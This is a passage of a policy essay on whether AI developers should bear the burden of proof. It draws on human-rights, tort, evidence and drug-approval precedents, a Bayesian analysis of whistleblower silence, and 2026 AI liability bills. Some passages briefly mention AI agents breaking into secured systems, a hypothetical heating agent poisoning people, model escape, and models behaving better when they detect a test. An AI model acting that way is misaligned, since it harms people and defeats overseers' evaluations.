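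To hold Honduras responsible, the Court required the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which brought the case, to show that officials carried out or tolerated a practice of disappearances and to link Velásquez's disappearance to it. The Commission showed that between 100 and 150 people had disappeared from 1981 to 1984, often in similar ways. Honduras could have answered with a serious investigation of its own, but hadn't carried one out. The Court found the state responsible even though nobody had established which men took Velásquez.

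A year later, the same Court ruled for Honduras in *Fairén Garbi and Solís Corrales*, a case about two Costa Rican travellers. It accepted that the practice existed but found too little evidence that officials had taken these two people. Even when an accused organisation controls the evidence, the accuser must first connect that organisation with the harm.

Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, if someone is healthy when the police arrest him and injured when they release him, the state has to give a plausible explanation. In *Salman v. Turkey* (2000), about a taxi driver who died after less than a day in police custody, the court said that the burden of proof may rest on the authorities to provide a "satisfactory and convincing explanation". Turkey blamed heart failure and said that attempts to revive him had broken his breastbone. The medical evidence didn't support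 this, and Turkey lost.

The rule applies only in custody, which is easy to prove and where almost everything that happens is known only to the police. The state can rebut the presumption with evidence such as medical records or proof that the injury predated custody. Courts have used the rule to hold states liable for deaths and injuries that no independent witness saw, though a judgment against a state doesn't punish the officers responsible.

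Both courts have dealt with attacks on people who gave evidence. In January 1988, gunmen killed a witness who had testified in the Honduran cases and another whom the Court had summoned. The Court ordered Honduras to protect the others, but reached its verdict on the evidence it had. Zeki Aksoy, who said that Turkish police had hung him by his arms, was shot dead in 1994 while his European case was pending. His lawyers said someone had threatened him to make him withdraw the case. The European court didn't hold Turkey responsible for the threat, but in 1996 it applied the presumption and found that police had tortured him, because Turkey couldn't explain the paralysis in his arms.

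### Accidents that suggest negligence

In 1863, an English court decided the case of a man named Byrne, who was hit by a barrel of flour as he walked past a warehouse in Liverpool. He couldn't show what anyone inside had done wrong. The court ruled for him anyway, because barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone is careless. Lawyers call this rule res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

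A claimant usually has to show that such accidents rarely happen without negligence, that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm, and that she didn't cause it herself. In most US states the jury may then infer negligence but doesn't have to. In California, the law presumes negligence until the defendant offers evidence of another cause, and the claimant then has to convince the jury. The rule has helped people injured in surgery or by falling objects and exploding bottles. It is weaker than the custody rule because a defendant often needs only a credible alternative explanation.

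The most useful case for AI is *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed at a California hospital and woke up with a shoulder injury that led to paralysis. Because he had been unconscious, he couldn't say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The state's Supreme Court required all of them to explain the injury. At the retrial they said they had seen nothing, and the judge found against them.

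*Ybarra* meant that members of a group who could otherwise protect one another risked liability if they stayed silent. It also made some people who had probably done nothing wrong pay damages, and many courts outside California have declined to follow it. The rule is less unfair to a company, because a company is normally liable for what its employees do at work, whichever of them made the mistake.

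### Witnesses whom a party has silenced

In a US trial, a party can lose the right to exclude an absent witness's untested statements if it wrongfully caused her absence, or went along with someone else doing so, and meant to keep her from testifying. This rule, called forfeiture by wrongdoing, appears in Rule 804(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence.

The idea goes back at least to *Reynolds v. United States* (1879), in which a man accused of bigamy in Utah wouldn't tell officials where his alleged second wife was when they came to summon her. The Supreme Court allowed her testimony from an earlier trial to be used against him. The modern rule dates from 1997. It applies in civil as well as criminal cases, and to the government as well as defendants.

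A judge decides by a preponderance of the evidence whether the party silenced the witness. The party can answer that someone else made the threat without its agreement, that the witness stayed away for another reason, or that it acted for a different purpose. In *Giles v. California* (2008), a man had killed his former girlfriend, who had earlier told the police that he had threatened her. The Supreme Court held that he lost his constitutional right to object to her statement only if he had killed her to stop her from testifying.

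Forfeiture lets the jury hear what the witness said, but it doesn't shift the burden of proof, and the jury can still disbelieve it. The party that silenced her can also attack her honesty, as it could have if she had appeared. The rule has mostly helped prosecutors in cases of murder, gang crime and domestic violence, and there is little case law on how it applies to a company.

### Dangerous products and activities

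Drug companies have to prove that a new drug is safe before they can sell it. The US has required them to submit evidence of safety since 1938, the year after a company killed more than 100 people by selling an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent. No law had required the company to test the mixture. Since 1962, companies have also had to prove that a new drug works, normally through controlled trials. If the tests don't show that a drug is safe, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to refuse it, and the agency doesn't need to show that the drug is dangerous.

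The best-known success is keeping thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide, off the US market. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the American applicant, Merrell, for more evidence, and Merrell never got approval. But Merrell had already given samples to more than 1,000 US doctors as an experiment, and some American babies were harmed. The 1962 reforms therefore tightened control over testing as well as sales. The FDA later reviewed 3,443 products that had been on the market before the reforms and found 1,051 (31%) ineffective.

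Patients may die waiting for a good drug to be approved, and they are harder to count than the victims of a bad one. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Others replied that the decline began earlier and also happened in other countries.

An approval regime also depends on the maker's own records. In 1960 the FDA approved another Merrell drug, MER/29, for lowering cholesterol. Beulah Jordan, a former laboratory technician, said a superior had told her to falsify data from a test on monkeys. The FDA heard about it because her husband shared rides to work with one of its inspectors. Merrell withdrew the drug in 1962, after it had caused cataracts, and later pleaded no contest to criminal charges. Without an insider's account, the FDA might have continued to rely on Merrell's records.

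Some countries also shift the burden of proof after dangerous activities cause harm. Under Article 2050 of Italy's Civil Code, anyone who causes damage through an activity that is dangerous by nature, or because of the means used, must pay compensation unless they prove that they took all suitable measures to prevent it. The rule doesn't require a regulator to approve anything in advance, but it helps only after harm has occurred, and only if a judge, deciding case by case, finds that the activity was dangerous.

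### A witness who withdraws after a threat

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that manages home heating. The agent turns off the exhaust fans on two boilers, and a woman in Munich and a man in Chicago get carbon monoxide poisoning. Both sue. An engineer at the developer swears in a written statement that the agent did the same thing in testing and that managers released it anyway. A week before she is due to testify, someone sends her a photograph of her children's school, and she refuses to appear.

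| Rule | If a manager sent the photograph | If nobody can trace it |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive, in Munich | The developer still has to disclose its tests | The same |
| Custody rule, if courts extended it to companies | The developer has to explain what its tests showed | The same |
| Res ipsa loquitur, in Chicago | The jury may infer negligence if the agent's control of the fans is clear | The same |
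| Forfeiture by wrongdoing, in Chicago | The jury hears her statement if the manager acted for the company | The developer can object, and the statement will probably stay out |
| Approval before sale | The developer has already had to submit its tests | The same |

The woman in Munich is in the strongest position. Two identical failures on one night should make her claim plausible, and a heating agent that poisons someone in ordinary use might count as an obvious malfunction. The court could therefore presume a defect without hearing from the engineer. German civil courts have no general rule against second-hand statements, so the judge could also read the engineer's sworn statement, though it would carry less weight because nobody had questioned her.

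The man in Chicago would have to show that the agent stopped the fan, rather than the boiler or its installer. The Munich failure helps him, because two installers in different countries are unlikely to have made the same mistake. To use forfeiture, he must usually first have a judge order the engineer to testify and show that she still refuses, which puts more pressure on someone already frightened. He must then connect the photograph to the company, and if the court's calendar and witness list were public, anyone could have sent it. A judge might still admit her statement under a narrow exception for unusually trustworthy evidence, but the man couldn't count on that.

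The rules based on control or danger also have a weakness when the developer hands over incomplete records. If the failed run is missing from its test records, the engineer may be the only person who can tell the court what to look for. A regulator that approved the agent on an incomplete file may also need an insider to tell it what is missing, as the FDA found with MER/29. The engineer's statement would help even if the jury never heard it, because the claimants' lawyers could use it to request that run.

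None of these rules would shift the burden of proof merely because someone had threatened a witness. That is sensible, since an online supporter of the company, or someone hoping to see it blamed, could have sent the photograph without its knowledge.

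## Should AI developers carry the burden of proof?

No existing rule presumes a frontier developer guilty because no insider will talk. Three kinds of proposal would move more of the burden of proof onto developers. People often discuss them together, but they would take effect under different conditions.

| Proposal | What triggers it | What the developer would have to prove | Closest existing model |
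|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety in advance | The developer wants to train or release a model | The model is safe enough | US drug approval |
| Presumption after harm | An AI system is involved in serious harm | The harm wasn't the developer's fault | The EU's Product Liability Directive and Italy's rule on dangerous activities |
| Presumption after obstruction | A court finds that the developer destroyed evidence or intimidated a witness | It didn't commit the misconduct that the missing evidence concerned | Adverse inference from deliberately destroyed records |

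A duty to prove safety in advance could stop a developer that has done nothing wrong but can't answer a question about its model. A presumption against developers that obstruct an investigation would affect only a developer already proved to have interfered with evidence.

### Proof of safety in advance

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposed law published in December 2026, would require independent safety tests before a company uses or deploys dangerous AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. Whether a testing rule gives the developer the burden of proof depends on what happens when the results are unclear. The developer has the burden if the model stays switched off until someone resolves the doubt, but the regulator has it if the regulator must point to a failed test.

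Some bills would give developers little chance to meet a burden of proof. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The act would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the US has a federal agency to guard against the risks. One of its criteria for superintelligence is the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, an ability that OpenAI's agents showed in July.

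Supporters of requiring proof in advance argue that nobody can pay compensation for a catastrophe. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale have proposed treating some AI systems as unlawful until their developers show that the systems are, among other things, accurate and not discriminatory.

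Industry and some legislators have opposed much weaker rules. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft bill that would have stopped states from requiring tests before release. According to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*, a trade group for major technology firms praised the draft, and the consumer group Public Citizen criticised it for leaving oversight largely to the federal government. The draft would still have required developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office.

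The FRONTIER Act, which the pair proposed later that month, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The government would therefore carry the burden of proof, and would often need evidence held by the developer to meet it.

Anthropic's draft bill would place a heavier burden on the government. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The leading laboratories have disclosed no incident that did that much harm. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes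 law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments".

The draft's best provision for investigators requires outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. This would give the government evidence it hadn't known to ask for. But as Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* points out, the laboratories might be paying those evaluators.

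### Presumption after harm

On 7 October 2026, Trahan released another draft, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Grande (2026) notes in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day. Her framework would make developers report incidents promptly, which could supply some of the evidence that people suing them need.

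Crowell & Moring groups the CLAIM Act with Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act as bills that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. A right to sue would help a victim like Hugging Face, which couldn't use the EU Directive, but it doesn't by itself determine who has to prove what. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that the senators' bill would make developers liable for leaving out reasonable safeguards when they "knew, or had reason to know" that an agent could hack. The accuser would presumably have to prove that the developer met this standard, mostly from the developer's own files.

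The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, comes closer to a presumption. It would classify AI systems as products. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, a claimant could use circumstantial evidence to support an inference of a defect if the harm is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. This resembles the old rule about the falling flour barrel. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a product that breaks a safety law would also count as defective for the risks that law addresses, and a developer could be liable for an unreasonably dangerous product even after taking "all possible care".

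That last provision imposes strict liability, so a developer is liable however careful it was. A presumption of fault is milder because a careful developer can rebut it. Neither helps much if the claimant can't show that the AI system caused the harm. For design defects, the AI LEAD Act would also require the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design was feasible, which is hard for anyone who has never seen how the developer trains its models. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would drop this requirement where a design is "manifestly unreasonable", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

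Hawley asks why parents can sue over a defective toy car but not over AI. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* lists the American Association for Justice among the bill's supporters. Its members are trial lawyers, who would earn fees from the lawsuits. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) argues that strong product liability makes companies think about safety while designing a product. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil went further in a 2024 paper, proposing strict liability for AI harms, with punitive damages where an accident reveals a risk too large for anyone to insure.

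The Trump administration also praises liability, but as a reason not to change the law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts doubt that existing laws are strong enough, and few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent causes damage. Developers and users both shape what a model does, so each can blame the other for the damage.

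Some critics doubt that lawsuits are the right tool. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) argues that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies, and that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. A licensed engineer would have a professional duty that competes with her loyalty to the company, which might also make her more willing to speak up. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes an approach opposite to a presumption, in which companies get immunity from liability in exchange for outside audits and disclosure.

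### Presumption after obstruction

No AI bill seems to presume misconduct when a developer obstructs an investigation or intimidates a witness. The nearest published idea is in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which says that companies that hide known risks should face "real consequences" and compares AI with nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has also warned developers that it won't tolerate delayed notification of incidents, as Eastland reports, but it didn't specify any consequences. A fine for hiding something is easier to write into law than a presumption, but it may deter less, because a company could prefer a fine of known size to a verdict on what it was hiding.

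The EU came closest with its withdrawn AI Liability Directive, under which a court would have presumed a breach of duty if a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence. That rule covered records, and the proposal had no similar rule for witnesses.

OpenAI's response to the news publishers suggests how companies would react to such a presumption. When the publishers asked the judge to treat systematic copying as proven because OpenAI had lost logs, OpenAI accused them of trying to avoid proving their case. That objection is reasonable when the proposed finding is much broader than the lost evidence, but it would be weaker if the presumption covered only what the missing log or silenced witness could have proved.

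### The argument for shifting the burden

The case for moving the burden has four premises:

1. The developer holds the evidence.
2. Pressure can deter the witnesses.
3. Silence is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong.
4. Missing a danger costs more than a wrongful finding.

Developers no longer hold all the evidence, though. A victim has its own server logs, METR has staff inside Anthropic, and the EU AI Office can demand access to a model. A regulator that can get the records could use them to prove its case in the usual way. Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the industry's lack of transparency. Their "trust but verify" approach relies on disclosure, outside evaluators and whistleblower protection.

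But these sources are patchy. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but not whether OpenAI's staff had received warnings. A subpoena works poorly for a log that nobody outside the company knows exists. The premise therefore supports making the developer explain itself, which is a burden of production. It supports a burden of persuasion only for facts that remain hidden after the developer has answered.

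The premise about witnesses has a gap too, since showing that pressure can deter someone doesn't show that it did. OpenAI's exit agreements and its subpoenas to critics are documented, but nobody has proved that the company meant to frighten witnesses, and some of its staff have criticised it openly. Defenders of the premise can reply that pressure needn't be unlawful to deter witnesses. An engineer with unsold shares and a visa that depends on her job has reasons to keep quiet even if her managers behave perfectly. But she would have the same reasons at a company with nothing to hide, so this kind of pressure can only make silence less informative and can't count against the company.

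### What silence is worth

If ten people would know about a skipped safety test and nobody has mentioned one, that seems like good evidence that the company ran the test. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely each of them would have been to speak up if the company had skipped it.

Imagine 1,000 developers, of which 300 have skipped a required test. This is a 30% prior, the probability before anyone looks at the evidence. At each of the 300, ten insiders know, and each would tell an investigator with a probability of 20%. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11%. So 32 of the 300 guilty companies are silent, along with all 700 innocent ones, which have nothing to report:

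32 ÷ (32 + 700) ≈ 4%

Silence has cut the probability of misconduct from 30% to about 4%, which strongly favours the company.

Now suppose that intimidation at every company cuts each insider's chance of speaking to 2%. The chance that all ten keep quiet rises to 0.98 to the power of 10, or about 82%, so 245 guilty companies are silent:

245 ÷ (245 + 700) ≈ 26%

Silence is now only weak evidence, so the probability is close to the 30% prior. Making silence less informative can't raise the probability above 30%, because silence that carries no information leaves the prior unchanged.

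It rises above 30% only if intimidation is itself evidence. Suppose 60% of guilty companies intimidate their staff and only 20% of innocent ones do. The companies that intimidate are then 180 guilty ones, of which 147 are silent, and 140 innocent ones, which are all silent:

147 ÷ (147 + 140) ≈ 51%

The increase in probability comes entirely from the intimidation, which alone would raise it to 56%. The silence then lowers it slightly, because even frightened people sometimes talk.

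These results depend heavily on the inputs. The table changes one of them at a time.

| | Silence, staff free to speak | Silence, intimidation equally common everywhere | Silence, intimidation three times as common under misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% prior, ten insiders | 4% | 26% | 51% |
| 10% prior, ten insiders | 1% | 8% | 21% |
| 50% prior, ten insiders | 10% | 45% | 71% |
| 30% prior, three insiders | 18% | 29% | 55% |
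| 30% prior, fifty insiders | Almost 0% | 14% | 32% |

Fifty people would find it hard to keep a secret, even under pressure to stay quiet, so an investigator should find out how many people would have known before drawing any conclusion from their silence.

The hardest input to estimate is how much more often guilty companies intimidate people. If misconduct makes intimidation only one and a half times as likely, the 51% falls to 34%. If it makes intimidation five times as likely, the figure rises to 64%. The ratio should differ with the kind of pressure. It is probably close to one for an exit agreement that every departing employee signs, because a company would use it whether or not it had skipped a test. It is much higher when a manager mentions an engineer's visa the day before she testifies about that test. It may be close to one for an anonymous threat, since an online supporter could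 send it without knowing whether the company had done anything wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the ten people decide independently, which is unlikely because colleagues talk to each other and often follow a respected senior person. If all ten always did the same thing, and spoke with a probability of 20%, silence would lower the 30% to only about 26%, even with no intimidation. Silence can therefore be weak evidence even at a decent company, and anyone who wants to hold that weakness against the company has to show that the company caused it.

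Nobody has good measurements of how likely AI employees are to report misconduct, so the 20% and the 2% are only illustrations. The argument also doesn't apply to cases where people have spoken, as several OpenAI insiders have, because investigators can check what they said directly.

### How sure a decision-maker has to be

The premise about costs determines how much certainty to demand. The legal scholar John Kaplan set out a rule for this in 1968. Let *p* be the probability of misconduct, *W* the cost of a wrongful finding, and *M* the cost of missing real misconduct. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is better when:

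*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

If wrongly finding misconduct is as bad as missing it, the threshold for a finding is a 50% probability of misconduct, the ordinary civil standard. If missing misconduct is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%.

The harm from each kind of error depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. Most of the ratios below are illustrative, but the one for criminal convictions follows the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

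| Measure | How bad it is to hold back wrongly, compared with acting wrongly | Threshold | Which of 4%, 26% and 51% is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to keep records and admit an inspector | Nine times as bad | 10% | 26% and 51% |
| One-month pause for outside tests | Three times as bad | 25% | 26% and 51% |
| Ordinary damages | Equally bad | 50% | 51% |
| Heavy punitive fine | One-third as bad | 75% | None |
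| Criminal conviction | One-tenth as bad | 91% | None |

The pause and the damages clear their thresholds by about one percentage point, so a slightly lower prior would reverse both.

The main objection to a low threshold is that it would cover too many developers. The 30% prior already exceeds the 10% and 25% thresholds, so the rule would justify inspecting and pausing every developer before anyone had found anything. If someone counts a missed danger as 1,000 times worse than a wrongful finding, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and almost every developer exceeds it. Careful and careless companies would then be treated the same, so the rule would give neither a reason to be careful.

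Part of the answer is to count in *M* only the harm that the measure would prevent. Fining a company for last year's skipped test may do little to prevent a catastrophe next year, however large that catastrophe would be. The rest is to reserve low thresholds for measures that are easy to reverse. Regulators routinely inspect banks and aircraft without suspecting wrongdoing. Even a short halt may be affordable for a large developer. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to The Straits Times, and by autumn the company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion.

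The rule also gives developers a reason to protect whistleblowers. In the example, if a company's staff are free to speak but report nothing, the probability of misconduct is 4%, which is too low even for an inspection order. A company that frightens its staff can't benefit from their silence in this way.

### Objections, and which proposals they damage

A developer can't prove that a model will never do something dangerous. If 10,000 test runs produce no escape, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true escape rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A company that then ran 20,000 agents could still see about six escape. Even that bound holds only if the tests resemble real use, and a model may behave better when it detects a test.

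This objection seriously weakens the case for requiring proof of safety in advance. Supporters can answer that drug makers don't have to prove a drug harmless either, only to meet a stated standard of evidence. Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others drew a harsher conclusion in *Science* in 2024, arguing that governments shouldn't let anyone build a highly capable planning agent if tests can't show that it is safe. The objection matters less after harm, when the developer has to prove what it did, such as which tests it ran and which safeguards were on. If the developer has obstructed the investigation, it has to prove even less, and if it can't because it destroyed the log, that is its own fault.

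False accusations are mainly a problem for a presumption of fault after harm. DT Next's *Product liability*, a reprinted newspaper editorial, mentions a widow who is suing OpenAI because the man suspected of killing her husband at Florida State University allegedly used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. She may have a good case. But if ChatGPT's involvement were enough to presume fault, OpenAI would have to prove it was not at fault after every crime whose perpetrator had asked ChatGPT a question. The editorial compares AI to a tiger, whose owner is liable for a bite however carefully she guarded it. Unlike a tiger, a chatbot may have been following a stranger's instructions. The EU Directive handles this better by requiring the claimant to show first that a causal link is likely.

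A presumption that applies after obstruction could be abused in a different way. A rival, or an investor betting that a developer's shares will fall, could fake a threat to a witness. Requiring proof that the company was responsible would remove most of this risk, but some companies that hide their role well would then escape the presumption.

Using a developer's records to prove fault can encourage secrecy, because lawyers may tell engineers to write less down. The Hawley and Murphy bill has this problem, since a developer that never tests whether its agent can hack may find it easier to deny knowing that it could. A "had reason to know" standard only partly fixes this. A presumption against the developer after harm works better, because a developer with no records has nothing to rebut it with. A presumption after obstruction would discourage destroying records, but a company could avoid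 it by never creating them, so the law would also need to require logs. Secrecy is most dangerous under advance approval when the developer runs its own tests, because it can submit the good results and leave out the bad ones.

Offering companies immunity in exchange for openness, as in the approach ARI describes, would reduce their incentive to hide problems. But it would leave victims without compensation, and it can't reward a company for revealing something nobody can check.

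Requiring proof in advance is the most likely of the three approaches to protect established developers, because smaller companies would have to spend a larger share of their revenue on it. If proving a model safe cost $20 million, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year and 40% for one earning $50 million. Anthropic's proposal reduces this problem by exempting smaller companies. According to Baker Botts, it would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. According to MeriTalk, Hawley opposes giving AI companies any role in drafting the rules.

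After harm occurs, small firms may have to pay more for insurance, or may go bankrupt and leave victims with nothing. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some state bills offer a safe harbour to companies that follow an official risk framework. Large firms with compliance departments will find that easiest. A presumption that applies after a company obstructs an investigation costs an honest company almost nothing, whatever its size.

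The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits how far a legislature can presume facts against a defendant. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi law that presumed a railroad careless when its trains hurt someone, because the railroad only had to offer some evidence to rebut the presumption. In *Western & Atlantic Railroad v. Henderson* (1929) it struck down a Georgia law that presumed the railroad careless in crossing collisions, because a collision might be the driver's fault or nobody's. A strong presumption against AI developers could fail for the same reason when a user's instructions might have caused the harm. The AI LEAD Act would also cover harm that happened before it became law, which Mondaq says raises due process concerns.

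A presumption against a developer that has obstructed an investigation has stronger legal support. In *Hammond Packing v. Arkansas* (1909), the US Supreme Court upheld a default judgment against a company that had refused to produce witnesses and documents, reasoning that the refusal implied its defence had no merit. A company must still get a hearing on whether it obstructed the investigation.

**The criminal presumption of innocence.** The Hawley and Murphy bill includes criminal liability, and Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* calls for executives to face prison because its author distrusts the officials who would run a regulator.

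Prosecutors could not use any of the three proposals to convict anyone, because they must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court rejected a jury instruction that could have shifted the burden of proof on intent to the defendant. A jury may still treat a proven threat to a witness as evidence of guilt, and prosecutors can charge the threat as a separate crime.

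The objection also affects civil cases indirectly. To rebut a civil presumption, a company may need its engineers to testify while a criminal investigation is open, as Florida's investigation of OpenAI was in 2026. Engineers can refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them, and the company could then lose because of a silence it didn't cause. Judges can pause the civil case until the criminal one ends, but that delays any remedy and gives witnesses more time to forget.
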